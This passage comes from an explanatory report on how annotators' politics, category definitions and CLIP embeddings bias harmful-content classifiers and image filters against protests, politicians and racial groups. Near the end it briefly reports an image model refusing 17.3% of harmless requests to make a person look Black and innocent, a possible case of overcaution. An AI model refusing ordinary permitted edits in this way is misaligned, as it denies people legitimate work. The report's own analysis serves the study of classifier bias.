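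The same researchers compared Perspective's scores for the anti-Black posts with the annotators' racism ratings. The scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of annotators low in them. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers call this part a pilot study, so the result is weak evidence about whose judgments Perspective reproduced.

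*Embracing Training Dataset Bias for Automated Harmful Detection* (Schöpke-Gonzalez, Kim and Hemphill, 2025) analysed how 2,180 US annotators judged whether 101 social media comments were harmful. Institutional affiliations (religion and political party) influenced the labels most, followed by values (political ideology) and then identities such as age, gender and race. Party and ideology are closely related in the United States, so the order of the first two may not mean much. The low ranking of identities matters more, because a team balanced by age, gender and race can still be politically lopsided.

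Most datasets then reduce the annotators' judgments to a majority vote. Suppose 40% of a large pool would call a post offensive. A majority vote of five people from the pool would label it offensive about 32% of the time, and a vote of 123 people would do so about 1% of the time. Adding annotators makes the label more repeatable, but also more likely to match the pool's majority view. In the study of 641 people, 59% were liberal and 29% conservative. On posts that divide liberals and conservatives, a classifier trained on that group's majority votes would mostly learn the liberal view, and one trained on votes from a pool with the opposite balance would mostly learn the conservative view.

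### What the instructions ask

Annotators with the same beliefs can still choose different labels if they are given different definitions. One of the swearing posts that Sap and colleagues used complains that mosquito bites "fucking hurt". *"HOT" ChatGPT* (2023), which had a language model annotate comments, used three definitions that probably would not all apply to this post. A "hateful" comment expresses hatred toward a group or is meant to insult its members, so the post is not hateful. An "offensive" comment need only be "obscene", and many annotators would say that this one is. A "toxic" comment, as Jigsaw also defines it, is likely to make people leave a discussion, and few people would leave over this post.

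The last definition requires annotators to predict how other people will react. The rating form in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) also mentions comments that would make a user "give up on sharing their perspective". A blunt post about abortion might drive away one reader and encourage another to reply, so the label can depend on which reader the annotator imagines.

### Violence in protest photographs

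Images raise the same problem, and protest photographs are a clear example. *Protest Activity Detection and Perceived Violence Estimation from Social Media Images* (Won, Steinert-Threlkeld and Joo, 2017) introduced the UCLA Protest Image Dataset to help political scientists study protests. It contains 40,764 images, of which 11,659 show protests. The researchers first searched the web for words such as "protest", "riot" and "demonstration" and for the names of major protests. They then trained a rough classifier on the results and used it to find more images on Twitter.

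Crowdworkers then labelled each protest image for ten visible features, such as fire, police, signs and children. Two workers judged each feature, and a third settled any disagreement. Violence was harder to label because people use rating scales differently, so Won and colleagues showed workers two protest images at a time and asked which looked more violent. Each image appeared in ten random pairs, and ten workers judged each of the 58,295 pairs.

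The Bradley–Terry model converts such choices into scores. It gives each image i a number s_i and assumes that

P(workers choose i over j) = σ(s_i − s_j)

where σ is the same squeezing function that turns a classifier's sum into a score. If eight of ten workers choose i, the gap that best fits this pair alone is log(8/2), or about 1.4. The model finds the set of numbers that best fits all the pairs together, so two images can be ranked even if nobody compared them directly. The published scores run from 0 to 1.

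This method avoids the inconsistent use of a scale, but its scores are only relative. Workers had to choose an image even when both showed a peaceful march, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that people would call the image violent. A company training a filter on the scores would need other evidence to decide what score counts as violent.

Images with fire (r = 0.57) and images with police or troops (0.37) got higher violence scores, while images with protest signs got lower ones (−0.48). The scores don't show who was violent. Won and colleagues compared five protest movements and found that Venezuela's protests scored highest, which they attribute partly to violent state repression. A photograph of police beating peaceful protesters could therefore get a high score, and a filter trained on such scores could remove evidence of the beating.

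The researchers also trained a neural network to predict the scores, and its predictions correlated at 0.90 with the workers' scores on new images. When they split the workers into two random groups, the groups' scores correlated at 0.72. A standard correction for the split suggests that no model could be expected to do much better than 0.91, so the network had learned nearly everything systematic in the workers' judgments, including any prejudice they shared.

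The model built by Won and colleagues predicted somewhat more violence for images with faces that another model classified as Black (r = 0.19) and less for images with faces classified as White (r = −0.17). Won and colleagues point out that the groups may have attended different protests, some more violent than others. That would be a real difference in content, but association bias could produce the same correlations.

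The network also made mistakes that the workers had not made. Its scores for an image of a "die-in", in which protesters lie on the ground and pretend to be dead, did not match the workers' ratings. Won and colleagues suspect that the network mistook the protesters for wounded people.

### The 2026 reanalysis

*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, May 2026) compared the violence scores with predictions of how political groups would react to the same images. The predictions came from a classifier trained on about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 US adults whose party, ideology and demographic details were known. Each rating recorded a person's attitude to an image on a seven-point scale. The classifier predicts whether one group will rate an image substantially more favourably than another. When comparing Democrats with Republicans, it correctly classified 68.7%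 of new images in the class it found harder.

Sirotkina applied the classifier to 2,343 protest images from the UCLA dataset. The higher an image's violence score, the more likely the classifier was to predict that Republicans would view it more favourably than Democrats would (r = 0.42). For other political comparisons, such as between low-income Democrats and high-income Republicans, the correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. The classifier tended to predict that Democrats would view images with signs and peaceful marches more favourably than Republicans would.

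Sirotkina concludes that perceived violence in these images "is not politically neutral". There are at least two ways to read this. The original workers' politics may have influenced which images they called violent. Or everyone may agree about which images are violent, while Republicans react more favourably than Democrats to something those images tend to contain, such as police. Sirotkina acknowledges that the reanalysis cannot distinguish these possibilities, because Won and colleagues did not record the workers' politics, and proposes collecting labels from annotators whose politics are known.

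The people whose ratings trained the classifier reported how they felt about images, mostly of immigration, and never rated violence. A correlation of 0.42 leaves more than 80% of the variation in violence scores unexplained.

A violence filter could change the political mix of a set of images even if no annotator was biased. If violent-looking images differ politically from peaceful ones, removing every image above a violence threshold would remove more of the images that Republicans are predicted to prefer. This effect would come from a real difference in content, and a company might accept it in order to remove violence.

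### Categories that forbid politics

Some category definitions treat political content itself as a harm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a set of 6,432 prompts for testing the safety of image generators. They derived its 14 risk categories from the usage policies of seven AI platforms and technology companies. Two of the categories come under "Political Sensitivity". "Political Figures" covers "any image depicting political leaders or public officials", and "Political Metaphor" covers images that express political views or criticism through symbols.

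The researchers also recorded why each image was risky. The most common reason under "Political Figures" was a clearly identifiable image of Donald Trump (9.6% of the category), "including official portraits" and photographs of press conferences, followed by Vladimir Putin (5.9%) and Joe Biden (3.5%). Abraham Lincoln's name is among the category's 20 most common keywords, and those for "Political Metaphor" include "satire", "critique" and "corruption".

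Under these definitions, a filter that lets through Biden's official portrait has made an error. Zhang and colleagues counted it as a failure that the image filter Q16 flagged only 32.8% of the images of political figures. Stable Diffusion 3 produced at least one image judged risky for 96.5% of the prompts about political figures, so its ability to draw presidents raised its measured risk. A list of names and other keywords caught 99.8% of these prompts. That is unsurprising, since the list came from the same prompts, but it shows that a prompt needs little more than a politician's name to fall into the category.

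A company can have good reasons for a broad rule, since image generators can produce convincing fake photographs of politicians and blocking all of them is easier than judging which ones deceive. But the definition is much broader than Qwen3Guard's written rule on politics, which requires false information. Zhang and colleagues gave annotators from several countries the same detailed definitions to reduce cultural subjectivity. This probably made the labels more consistent, but it can't make the definitions neutral, because all the annotators applied the same choice about what to count as harmful.

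The flags in this case come from a deliberate rule, but they could turn into association bias if someone reused the labels for another purpose. For example, an engineer might merge all 14 categories into a single "risky" class and train a general harm classifier on it. The classifier would then learn to treat politicians' faces as signs of harm, along with blood and weapons, and its users might not know that the original category forbade official portraits.

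### Disagreement about facts and about rules

Two annotators may label the same item differently because they noticed different things in it, or because they agree about what it contains but apply different rules. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) developed a way to infer each annotator's rules without asking for explanations, which are expensive to collect and often inaccurate.

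Their method first converts each text into a list of yes-or-no answers about its content, such as whether it mentions ammunition. One list covered 483 concepts. An AI model fills in the answers once, and the researchers then use them to fit a simple model to each annotator's labels. One version produces rules of the form "unsafe if A and B are present, or if C is present". Because the answers are the same for every annotator, any difference between two annotators' models should come from how they judge the content.

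As a test, the researchers told a language model to act as "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and then as "Bob", who considers drugs safe. The inferred rules correctly relied on drugs for Alice and weapons for Bob.

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to 350 conversations between people and chatbots, each rated by 123 people, and compared each rater's rules with rules inferred from experts' labels. Some raters had misunderstood the task. They were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but they marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful. Others disagreed with the experts about whether a chatbot may change the subject instead of objecting to a harmful remark, which the instructions left open. Ratings also differed between demographic groups. When a user claimed that the Earth is flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject, millennials tended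 to call the reply unsafe, while older raters more often accepted it. The researchers do not claim that age caused this difference.

These disagreements need different remedies. Better training can help annotators who misunderstood the task, and clearer instructions can settle cases the instructions left open. Neither will resolve a conflict of values, though the researchers concede that such a conflict is often hard to tell apart from an unclear rule.

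The method also separates facts from judgments less clearly than it is supposed to. It treats "manipulative or coordinated misinformation" as a factual concept, but people often disagree about whether a political message fits that description. The answers an AI model fills in therefore already contain a judgment on the disputed question.

The UCLA dataset allows a similar separation for images because its workers labelled visible features and violence separately. Whether a photograph shows police and whether the people on the ground are injured or acting are questions of fact, but the labelling rule determines whether a line of riot police makes a protest "violent".

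### Whether a neutral label exists

Some researchers reply that much of this disagreement is legitimate, so there is no neutral label against which to measure annotators' bias. Sirotkina describes two versions of this view, which is known as perspectivism. In the weak version, a correct answer exists and some annotators come closer to it, so researchers still combine annotators' judgments into one label. In the strong version, several answers can be valid for different groups, and researchers keep the whole distribution of judgments. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues go further and recommend that online communities deliberately choose biases that suit their users.

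The strong version is persuasive for questions such as whether a crude joke about a president is offensive, but less so for text in AAE. An annotator who mistakes a friendly greeting for an insult has misunderstood it, and that misreading isn't a valid perspective even when many others share it. Sirotkina likewise treats unclear categories and careless annotators as sources of disagreement that better design can reduce.

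Keeping every annotator's judgment only postpones the decision about what counts as harmful. A platform has to leave a post up or take it down, so if 40% of annotators call it harmful, someone must decide whether 40% is enough. A community that chooses its own standard can at least tell its members what it is. Explaining the standard is harder when a general classifier serves thousands of sites, or when users never see what a pretraining filter removed.

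Association bias would still be meaningful even if no label were neutral. People who disagree about whether political insults are harmful can still agree that the same insult shouldn't get a higher score when it names a different politician. Dialect is harder to test this way, because translating a sentence into another dialect changes its words, and people may disagree about whether the translation is equally harsh.

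## How image embeddings place politicians and social groups near harmful content

Filters that use CLIP to compare images with a few forbidden concepts need no labelled examples of harm, so annotators' judgments can't bias them directly. Any bias they have comes mainly from how CLIP arranges images and words, which it learned from the text that accompanies pictures on the web.

### How CLIP learns what is close to what

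In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe training CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text. They collected these by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. CLIP has one network that turns images into embeddings and another that does the same for text. Each training step takes 32,768 pairs and compares every image with every text, which gives about a billion combinations. Training adjusts both networks to raise the cosine similarity of the original pairs and lower that of all the other combinations.

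In effect, each image is a multiple-choice question with 32,768 possible captions. The probability that CLIP gives to caption j for image i is

P(j | i) = exp(s · cos(u_i, v_j)) / Σ_k exp(s · cos(u_i, v_k))

where u_i is the embedding of the image, v_j that of the caption, and s a scale that CLIP also learns, up to a maximum of 100. Training minimises −log P for the correct caption, and does the same in the other direction, with each caption as the question and the images as the answers. At the maximum scale, a caption with a similarity of 0.30 gets about 148 times the probability of one with 0.25, so small differences in similarity matter a great deal.

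This calculation does not take harm into account. A picture of a march and a picture of a riot end up close together if their captions share words such as "protesters", "police" and "crowd". When both pictures are in the same batch, training pushes the march picture away from the riot's caption, but only far enough that it is closer to its own caption.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can mislead a filter. Let the first number measure how much an image looks like a crowded street, and the second how much it shows people hurting each other. (CLIP's real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, few of which have such a neat meaning.) Suppose the word "riot" has the embedding (3, 2), a peaceful march (4, 1) and a fistfight in a kitchen (1, 3). The cosine formula given earlier then yields

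cos(march, riot) = (4·3 + 1·2) / (√17 · √13) = 14 / 14.9 = 0.94

cos(fight, riot) = (1·3 + 3·2) / (√10 · √13) = 9 / 11.4 = 0.79

A filter that blocks everything scoring above 0.9 on this concept blocks the march but not the fight. Because the march scores higher than the fight, any threshold low enough to block the fight also blocks the march.

*What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) gives an example of closeness through a shared scene. When the researchers drew a circle around a person in an ordinary photograph, CLIP became more likely to match it with "missing person" or "suspected murderer". They suspect that CLIP's training data included police footage and missing-person reports with people circled. Image generators can show the same kind of link in reverse, from label to scene. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), researchers asked a model to edit portraits so that the person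 looked innocent or criminal. When asked for "criminal", the model kept adding mugshot backgrounds and police booking placards until the researchers told it not to.

### The Stable Diffusion safety filter

The filter that came with Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, is a well-documented case in which CLIP's distances seem to have affected a politician. The filter, described earlier, blacks out an image if its CLIP embedding is too close to any of 17 sexual concepts, such as "nude" and "nsfw" (internet shorthand for "not safe for work"). Rando and colleagues report thresholds between 0.18 and 0.22. If the image is close to one of the three extra concepts, which are about children, the filter lowers every threshold by 0.01.

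These thresholds are low. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), which collected 5.85 billion captioned images from the web, required a similarity of at least 0.28 between an image and its English caption. It used a smaller CLIP model, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but an image apparently doesn't have to fit the description "nude" very well for the filter to block it. Checking each image against 17 concepts also creates more chances for a false alarm.

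Rando and colleagues came across the Trump result described earlier (8 of 15 swimsuit pictures blocked, and none for Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman") without searching systematically for false positives. With only 15 images, the true rate for Trump could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. They do not state how many images they made for each of the other prompts. If they made 15, the true rates for those could be as high as about 20%, but a filter that treated Trump and Biden alike would still produce a split as lopsided as 8 to 0 only about once in 900 tries. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but one case is weak evidence of how often the filter misjudges politicians.

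The images may also have differed in more than the face. If the generator showed Trump bare-chested in close-up and Biden up to his neck in water, a filter that ignored faces could have produced the same counts. The results for Cruz and "a woman" weigh against this explanation, since pictures of women in swimsuits presumably also showed a fair amount of skin. Rando and colleagues describe the blocked images they print as non-explicit, so those images were false positives whatever the cause.

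All of those images exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", and some came close to "uncensored" and "18+". Rando and colleagues list no match with "nude" or "naked". These matching terms are warning labels that people also put on gore and crude jokes. Caricatures and hostile jokes about Trump may often have carried such labels in CLIP's training data, but OpenAI has not published the data, so outsiders can't check. Two abstract pictures also set off the filter, and both came close to "nude", so it can evidently react to shapes or colours alone. Putting different faces on the same body would show more clearly whether Trump's face set off the filter.

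### Politicians, regions and religion inside CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined CLIP's individual neurons, the small units whose outputs the network combines into an embedding. Many react to one subject whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written name. Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they studied. They labelled about 650 images by hand to see what activated the Trump neuron. Over 90% of the images that activated it most strongly were related to Trump. It reacted more weakly to Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Pictures of Martin Luther King and rainbow flags pushed its output well below zero, but so did the rapper Eminem and the video game Fortnite, so the pattern isn't purely political.

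This neuron suggests why Trump's face might change an embedding more than Biden's, though it does not link Trump to sexual content. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, when Trump was president, and the researchers think that data from 2016 would probably have also produced a neuron for Hillary Clinton. They found another neuron that reacts to both hate speech and sexual content. If CLIP represents the two together, pictures that often appear beside abuse could end up near "nsfw" even if they show no nudity. It is unknown whether this happened in Stable Diffusion's filter. Most of the analysis covers a medium-sized CLIP model with a different architecture from the filter's.

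The evidence for an association between Muslims and terrorism is more direct. One neuron in CLIP reacts to pictures of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check that the association was not limited to one neuron, Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's whole response to pictures of single words, after subtracting the average response to 10,000 such pictures. "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", the highest for any word that doesn't contain "terror". Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" scored about 0.98, but that figure is inflated because all the pictures show black letters on a white background, and it is hard to interpret without the scores for unrelated words.

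OpenAI's summary of the study, *multimodal neurons*, also reports a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. A filter with "terrorism" among its concepts could therefore score harmless pictures of Muslims or the Middle East closer to its threshold. Goh and colleagues caution that a neuron for a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily make a model prejudiced. The hate speech neuron, for instance, might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it.

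### Race and crime labels

Web captions mention crime more often for images of some groups than for others. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to label the apparent race and gender of people in a public collection of 400 million captioned images. They selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. People who looked Middle Eastern were about three times as common among these images as in the whole collection, and people who looked Black were one and a half times as common. White and East Asian people were 22% less common. The person pictured could be a police officer, a victim or an actor rather than a criminal, but training on the image still pairs their face with the crime word.

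Girrbach and colleagues counted how often more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", appeared with pictures of women or of men. These counts accounted for 60–70% of the variation in the gender associations of CLIP models trained on the collection. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the captions with these words came with pictures of non-white people.

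Radford and colleagues at OpenAI tested their own model, CLIP, on 10,000 photographs of faces. CLIP assigned each face one label from a set containing 14 labels that named a race and a gender, four non-human labels such as "gorilla", and three crime labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). It assigned a crime label to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. The rate was 24.9% for White faces, 19.7% for Middle Eastern faces, 16.4% for Black faces and 1.3% for East Asian faces. CLIP assigned a non-human label to 14.4% of Black faces and to no more than 7.6% of any other racial group.

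CLIP may give White faces crime-related labels at a high rate because of which labels are available. If it confidently matches a face with a label for a Black man, for example, it won't choose "criminal". Adding the label "child" cut the share of children aged three to nine who got a crime or non-human label from 35.0% to 4.3%. The results also depend on the version of the model. When *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) repeated the test with another CLIP model, only 0.2% of Black faces got a non-human label.

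When Radford and colleagues used a model to label photographs of members of Congress, the results depended on the minimum probability a label needed. At 4%, the most likely labels included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "prisoner" and "mobster" began to appear for the men. A filter with a low threshold can therefore act on weak associations that a higher threshold would exclude.

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) left out the race and gender labels and added "human being" to the seven crime and non-human labels. They tested 14 public CLIP models on photographs of 597 people, all with neutral expressions and the same grey T-shirt. The photographs contain no sign of a crime, so a real difference in content cannot explain the results. The table shows how often three model designs labelled men "criminal" when trained on 400 million images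 and when trained on 2 billion.

| Men | Small model (ViT-B-32) | Small model (ViT-B-16) | Large model (ViT-L-14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 99.5% → 79.6% | 89.0% → 49.5% | 12.4% → 77.4% |
| Latino | 98.1% → 51.0% | 84.1% → 38.5% | 1.9% → 71.2% |
| White | 89.2% → 33.3% | 62.6% → 26.9% | 8.1% → 61.3% |
| Asian | 88.9% → 9.6% | 41.8% → 9.6% | 0.0% → 28.8% |

More data made the large model worse and the small ones better, so these results don't support a general rule about dataset size. The order of the groups varied less, with Black men getting the label most often in all six cases and Latino men coming second in five.

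The large model's jump is less dramatic than it looks because the larger dataset mostly shifted probability from "suspicious person" to "criminal". For Black men, the average probability of "criminal" rose by 63 points while that of "suspicious person" fell by 65. For Latino men, the changes were +69 and −75. The average probability of "human being" rose by 50 points for Asian men, compared with 1 point for Black men.

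Birhane and colleagues warn that other labels, or even a synonym for "human being", could reverse their results. Their tests also make the model choose the closest label, while a filter checks whether a similarity exceeds a fixed threshold. A face can be closer to "criminal" than to "human being" and still not be close enough to "criminal" for a filter to block it.

Models that answer in words show the bias in only some tests. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), four such models interpreted scenes that might or might not show a crime, and their answers did not differ significantly between images of Black and white people. But when the models could write freely about the images, all four associated the Black man with crime, while three associated white men with crime and none associated the white woman with it.

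### Q16 and the tagging of LAION-5B

Stable Diffusion's filter compares images with words that someone chose, whereas Q16, a widely used detector of "inappropriate" images, learns its comparison embeddings from examples. Q16 is named after a question in a standard form for describing datasets, which asks whether the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or cause anxiety.

Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, started from a collection of photographs that 2,716 people had rated from immoral to moral. They used the 962 photographs with low ratings and the 712 with high ones. Without changing CLIP itself, they adjusted two text embeddings, one negative and one positive, until most photographs were closer to the right one. Q16 flags an image with embedding u if

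cos(u, v_negative) > cos(u, v_positive)

It thus uses a single embedding for everything inappropriate, where systems with learned prototypes use several for each concept.

In tests by Schramowski and colleagues, Q16 correctly classified 96.3% of photographs it had not been trained on. But they had left out the 1,267 photographs with middling ratings, 43% of the collection, and pictures of protests or divisive politicians could easily fall in that range. The collection's negative concepts include discrimination and inequality, so Q16 may classify photographs that document an injustice as inappropriate, along with those that celebrate it.

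Q16 flagged 40,501 of the 1.3 million images in ImageNet, a standard image collection. The most frequent classes were gas masks (797 images), guillotines (783) and revolvers (725). Q16 also found swastikas and people in Ku Klux Klan uniform, which a dataset's owner would want to know about, and a pay phone with an obscene message about "bush" and the USA. Gas masks are harmless, but they appear in pictures of war and riots, and protesters wear them against tear gas. Q16 makes mistakes like this, and people disagree about what is inappropriate, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing images just because Q16 flags them. They meant it to help people inspect and describe a dataset.

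Schuhmann and colleagues used Q16 in this way on LAION-5B, tagging images without removing them. Frequent concepts among the flagged English-language images included terror, slavery, racism and hate, and many of the images were pornographic. Q16 could also tag Halloween costumes, films and comics. The tag doesn't distinguish a racist poster from a poster against racism, and both may have "racism" in the caption. Schuhmann and colleagues warn against relying on the tags to make a safe dataset, though anyone training a model can use them to discard images.

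### From UnsafeBench to newer image guards

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared eight classifiers on about 10,000 real and AI-generated images. Four of the five conventional classifiers, including Q16 and Stable Diffusion's filter, relied on CLIP, so switching from one to another would not necessarily have avoided CLIP's associations. The other three were general models that answer in words. The best of these was GPT-4V, which is long out of date. On average, the classifiers detected sexual and shocking images fairly well, with F1 scores near 0.8, but scored below 0.6 on hate, harassment and self-harm. Three of the researchers labelled the images, and their agreement was only moderate (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

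UnsafeBench is a poor guide to false positives on politics because "Political" is one of its 11 categories of unsafe image, which come from OpenAI's content policy for its DALL·E image generator. *SafeVision* (2025), which presents a newer image guard, defines a similar category that covers politicians, ballot boxes, protests, rallies, posters and political flags. A guard that blocks a peaceful march under this definition is applying a deliberate rule. A benchmark that follows the same rule counts the blocked march as a success, even if the guard blocked it because marches resemble riots. The same problem affects the low score that Zhang and colleagues gave Q16 on political figures, since Q16 has no rule against politicians.

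*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports scores for newer guards in nine categories that also appear in UnsafeBench. Google's ShieldGemma 2 scored 61.3 on political images and 47.3 overall, while Llama Guard scored 25 and 22.7. If the political category follows a rule like SafeVision's, a high score mainly reflects how well a guard enforces that rule. The paper also had 62 pairs of images judged under five written policies, and the share judged unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive to 59% under the strictest.

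Some guards now take the policy as input along with the image. *FVH-Bench* (2026) gave ShieldGemma 2 and another guard, Shieldstral, the same policy covering ten kinds of risk. The policy's disinformation rule requires "false or misleading claims", so an ordinary campaign photograph doesn't break it. A guard can still flag one because it shows a politician's face, but an auditor can compare each flag with the written rule, which makes errors easier to identify than with fixed embeddings.

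Built-in safeguards can also react to identity. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, the image model refused 79.3% of requests to make a person look Black and criminal, and 17.3% of requests to make a person look Black and innocent. Refusing the first kind may be a sensible precaution against racist images. The second kind doesn't portray anyone as criminal, though a rule against changing someone's apparent race could explain some of the refusals.

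None of these figures measures the false positive rate for harmless political images. Measuring it would require testing a classifier on images such as peaceful marches, official portraits and campaign posters, under a policy that clearly allows them, and comparing the results with those for non-political images that are otherwise similar, such as football crowds.

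## What learned prototypes of violence, hate and shock contain

Q16's single embedding gives little indication of why it flagged a particular picture. Systems with several concept prototypes are easier to inspect. Cai and colleagues learned 16 prototypes for each of seven harmful concepts and published the words closest to most of them. The words for "violence" include "protester", and those for "hate" include "patriots".

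Cai and colleagues' system performs concept erasure, which stops an image generator from drawing a chosen thing. They report that earlier methods erase narrow concepts such as Pikachu well, but when applied to violence, these methods remove most of the blood and leave gunfights and riots.

### From prompts to prototypes

The prototypes come from the pairs of prompts described earlier, one with a harmful concept and one without it. In one pair for "sexual", the second prompt replaced "artistic nude silhouette" with "casual clothing" and kept the dressing room, soft light and camera angle. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated images for both prompts from the same random starting points, so that the two sets would differ mainly in the concept.

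If u_ij is the CLIP embedding of the j-th image from prompt i, and u′_ik that of the k-th image from its twin, the differences are

d_ijk = u_ij − u′_ik

Each prompt has four images, so each of the 400 pairs yields 4 × 4 = 16 differences, for a total of 6,400 per concept. The centre m_k of each of the 16 clusters became an image prototype.

Stable Diffusion takes text as input, so each image prototype m_k needed a matching prompt. The researchers started with a short sequence of random numbers p_k in place of words. Over 2,000 steps, they adjusted the numbers to raise the cosine similarity between m_k and E(p_k), where E is CLIP's text encoder. The resulting numbers work as a prompt, although they don't correspond to any sentence a person could type.

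When a user enters a prompt c, the system picks the closest prototype,

k* = the k with the highest cos(E(c), E(p_k)), provided that this is at least τ

If no prototype reaches the threshold τ, the system does nothing. Otherwise it changes how the image develops. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and repeatedly predicts which part of the picture is noise, so that it can remove some of it. With erasure, the prediction becomes

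ε̃ = ε(z) + α[ε(z, c) − ε(z)] − β[ε(z, p_k*) − ε(z)]

where z is the unfinished picture, ε(z) the prediction without any text, and ε(z, c) the prediction with the user's prompt. The term with α pulls the picture towards the prompt, as in ordinary use. The term with β pushes it away from the prototype.

The push affects everything the prototype represents. If one prototype combines burning cars with crowds and placards, a prompt that matches it because of the placards will also lose some of its crowd. In the main test, the researchers pooled all 112 prototypes from the seven concepts, so a prompt about a patriotic parade could also match a prototype for hate.

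### The nearest words

Cai and colleagues compared each prototype with every token in CLIP's vocabulary to find out what it represents. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a run-together hashtag such as "gopdebate", used for debates between Republican candidates. The table lists the prototypes with the clearest links to politics or social groups and the four tokens published for each.

| Concept | Nearest tokens and their cosine similarities | Interpretation by Cai and colleagues |
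|---|---|---|
| Violence | protester (.17), riots (.16), woodstock (.15), beirut (.14) | Riots, protests and chaotic crowds |
| Violence | woodstock (.16), protester (.16), shakur (.16), riots (.14) | Counterculture and civil disobedience |
| Violence | goalscorer (.14), hardrock (.14), floyd (.13), escobar (.13) | Aggressive men linked to crime or fighting |
| Hate | usair (.15), americafirst (.15), merica (.15), patriots (.15) | "America First" slogans |
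| Hate | usair (.16), ussoccer (.14), usmnt (.13), patriotic (.13) | Patriotism used to exclude people |
| Shocking | kaepernick (.09), supremacist (.09), gopdebate (.08), zionist (.08) | Controversial political figures and protests |
| Shocking | nollywood (.09), nigerians (.09), blackhistorymonth (.08), farrakhan (.06) | Activism and racially charged images |
| Illegal activity | junkies (.15), homeless (.14), dealers (.14), poverty (.12) | Street poverty and drug use |
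| Illegal activity | graffiti (.23), streetart (.18), banksy (.18), mural (.17) | Large murals |

"Protester" also appears with a third violence prototype (.13), along with "sidewalks" and "blackandwhitephotography". Colin Kaepernick is an American football player who knelt during the national anthem to protest racial injustice, and Nollywood is Nigeria's film industry. Neither has an obvious connection to shocking images.

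Several of the names are ambiguous. "Floyd" could refer to George Floyd, whose killing by a police officer set off protests in 2020, but the neighbouring tokens fit the boxer Floyd Mayweather or the band Pink Floyd at least as well. "Shakur" may be the rapper Tupac Shakur. "Patriots" is also the name of an American football team. The tokens "ussoccer" and "usmnt" refer to the US national soccer team, so the hate prototypes may mainly represent the American flag, which both extremists and soccer fans wave. Such a prototype could affect harmless pictures of a Fourth of July parade.

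"Graffiti" dominates five of the 16 prototypes for illegal activity. Cai and colleagues attribute this to Stable Diffusion's training data. They argue that web captions often associate graffiti with vandalism and property damage, so the model learned to treat it as a main visual sign of crime. This is plausible, and would apply equally to "homeless", but they did not count captions to check it. The prompts may be a simpler explanation. If many of the 400 prompts for illegal activity described vandalism, graffiti would appear among the prototypes regardless of how web captions describe it.

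### How far to trust the word lists

The similarities in the table are low. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, and the version used by Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents each by 768 numbers. If all these embeddings pointed in random directions, the token nearest to a random vector would have a similarity of about .15 to it. This comparison is rough because real CLIP embeddings are not random. Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, note that CLIP's text embeddings share a large component in a common direction, which could raise or lower all the similarities together. Comparing "protester" with a typical token would be a better check, but the researchers would need to publish more than the top four.

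The evidence is weakest for "shocking". Cai and colleagues interpreted the political tokens under it, which scored .06 to .09, as political controversy. But they dismissed one of their prototypes for "sexual" as noise because its best matches, such as "natureuk" and "receptor", scored only .06 to .07.

Other lists also suggest that people can find a meaning in almost any four words. The token with the highest similarity to any violence prototype is "bartender" (.18), compared with .12 for "bloody". One hate prototype is closest to "atar", "halt", "hayat" and "hated", which have little in common except their spelling. A harassment prototype is closest to "smiles", "smiley", "joyful" and "laughter", and the researchers describe it as forced friendliness that causes discomfort.

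Research on language models gives a more general reason for caution. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained prompts made of numbers to perform five classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, while also rewarding each prompt for lying close to an unrelated text, such as a random sentence or the instructions for a different task. The prompts lost less than 2% of their accuracy on average, although their nearest words matched the unrelated text almost exactly. A prompt that classifies reviews correctly can therefore read like an instruction to do something else.

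The researchers searched deliberately for such misleading prompts, so they showed that these prompts exist, but not that training usually produces them. They also interpreted each position in a prompt separately. Cai and colleagues apparently compared whole embeddings, which is closer to how the Cai system chooses a prototype.

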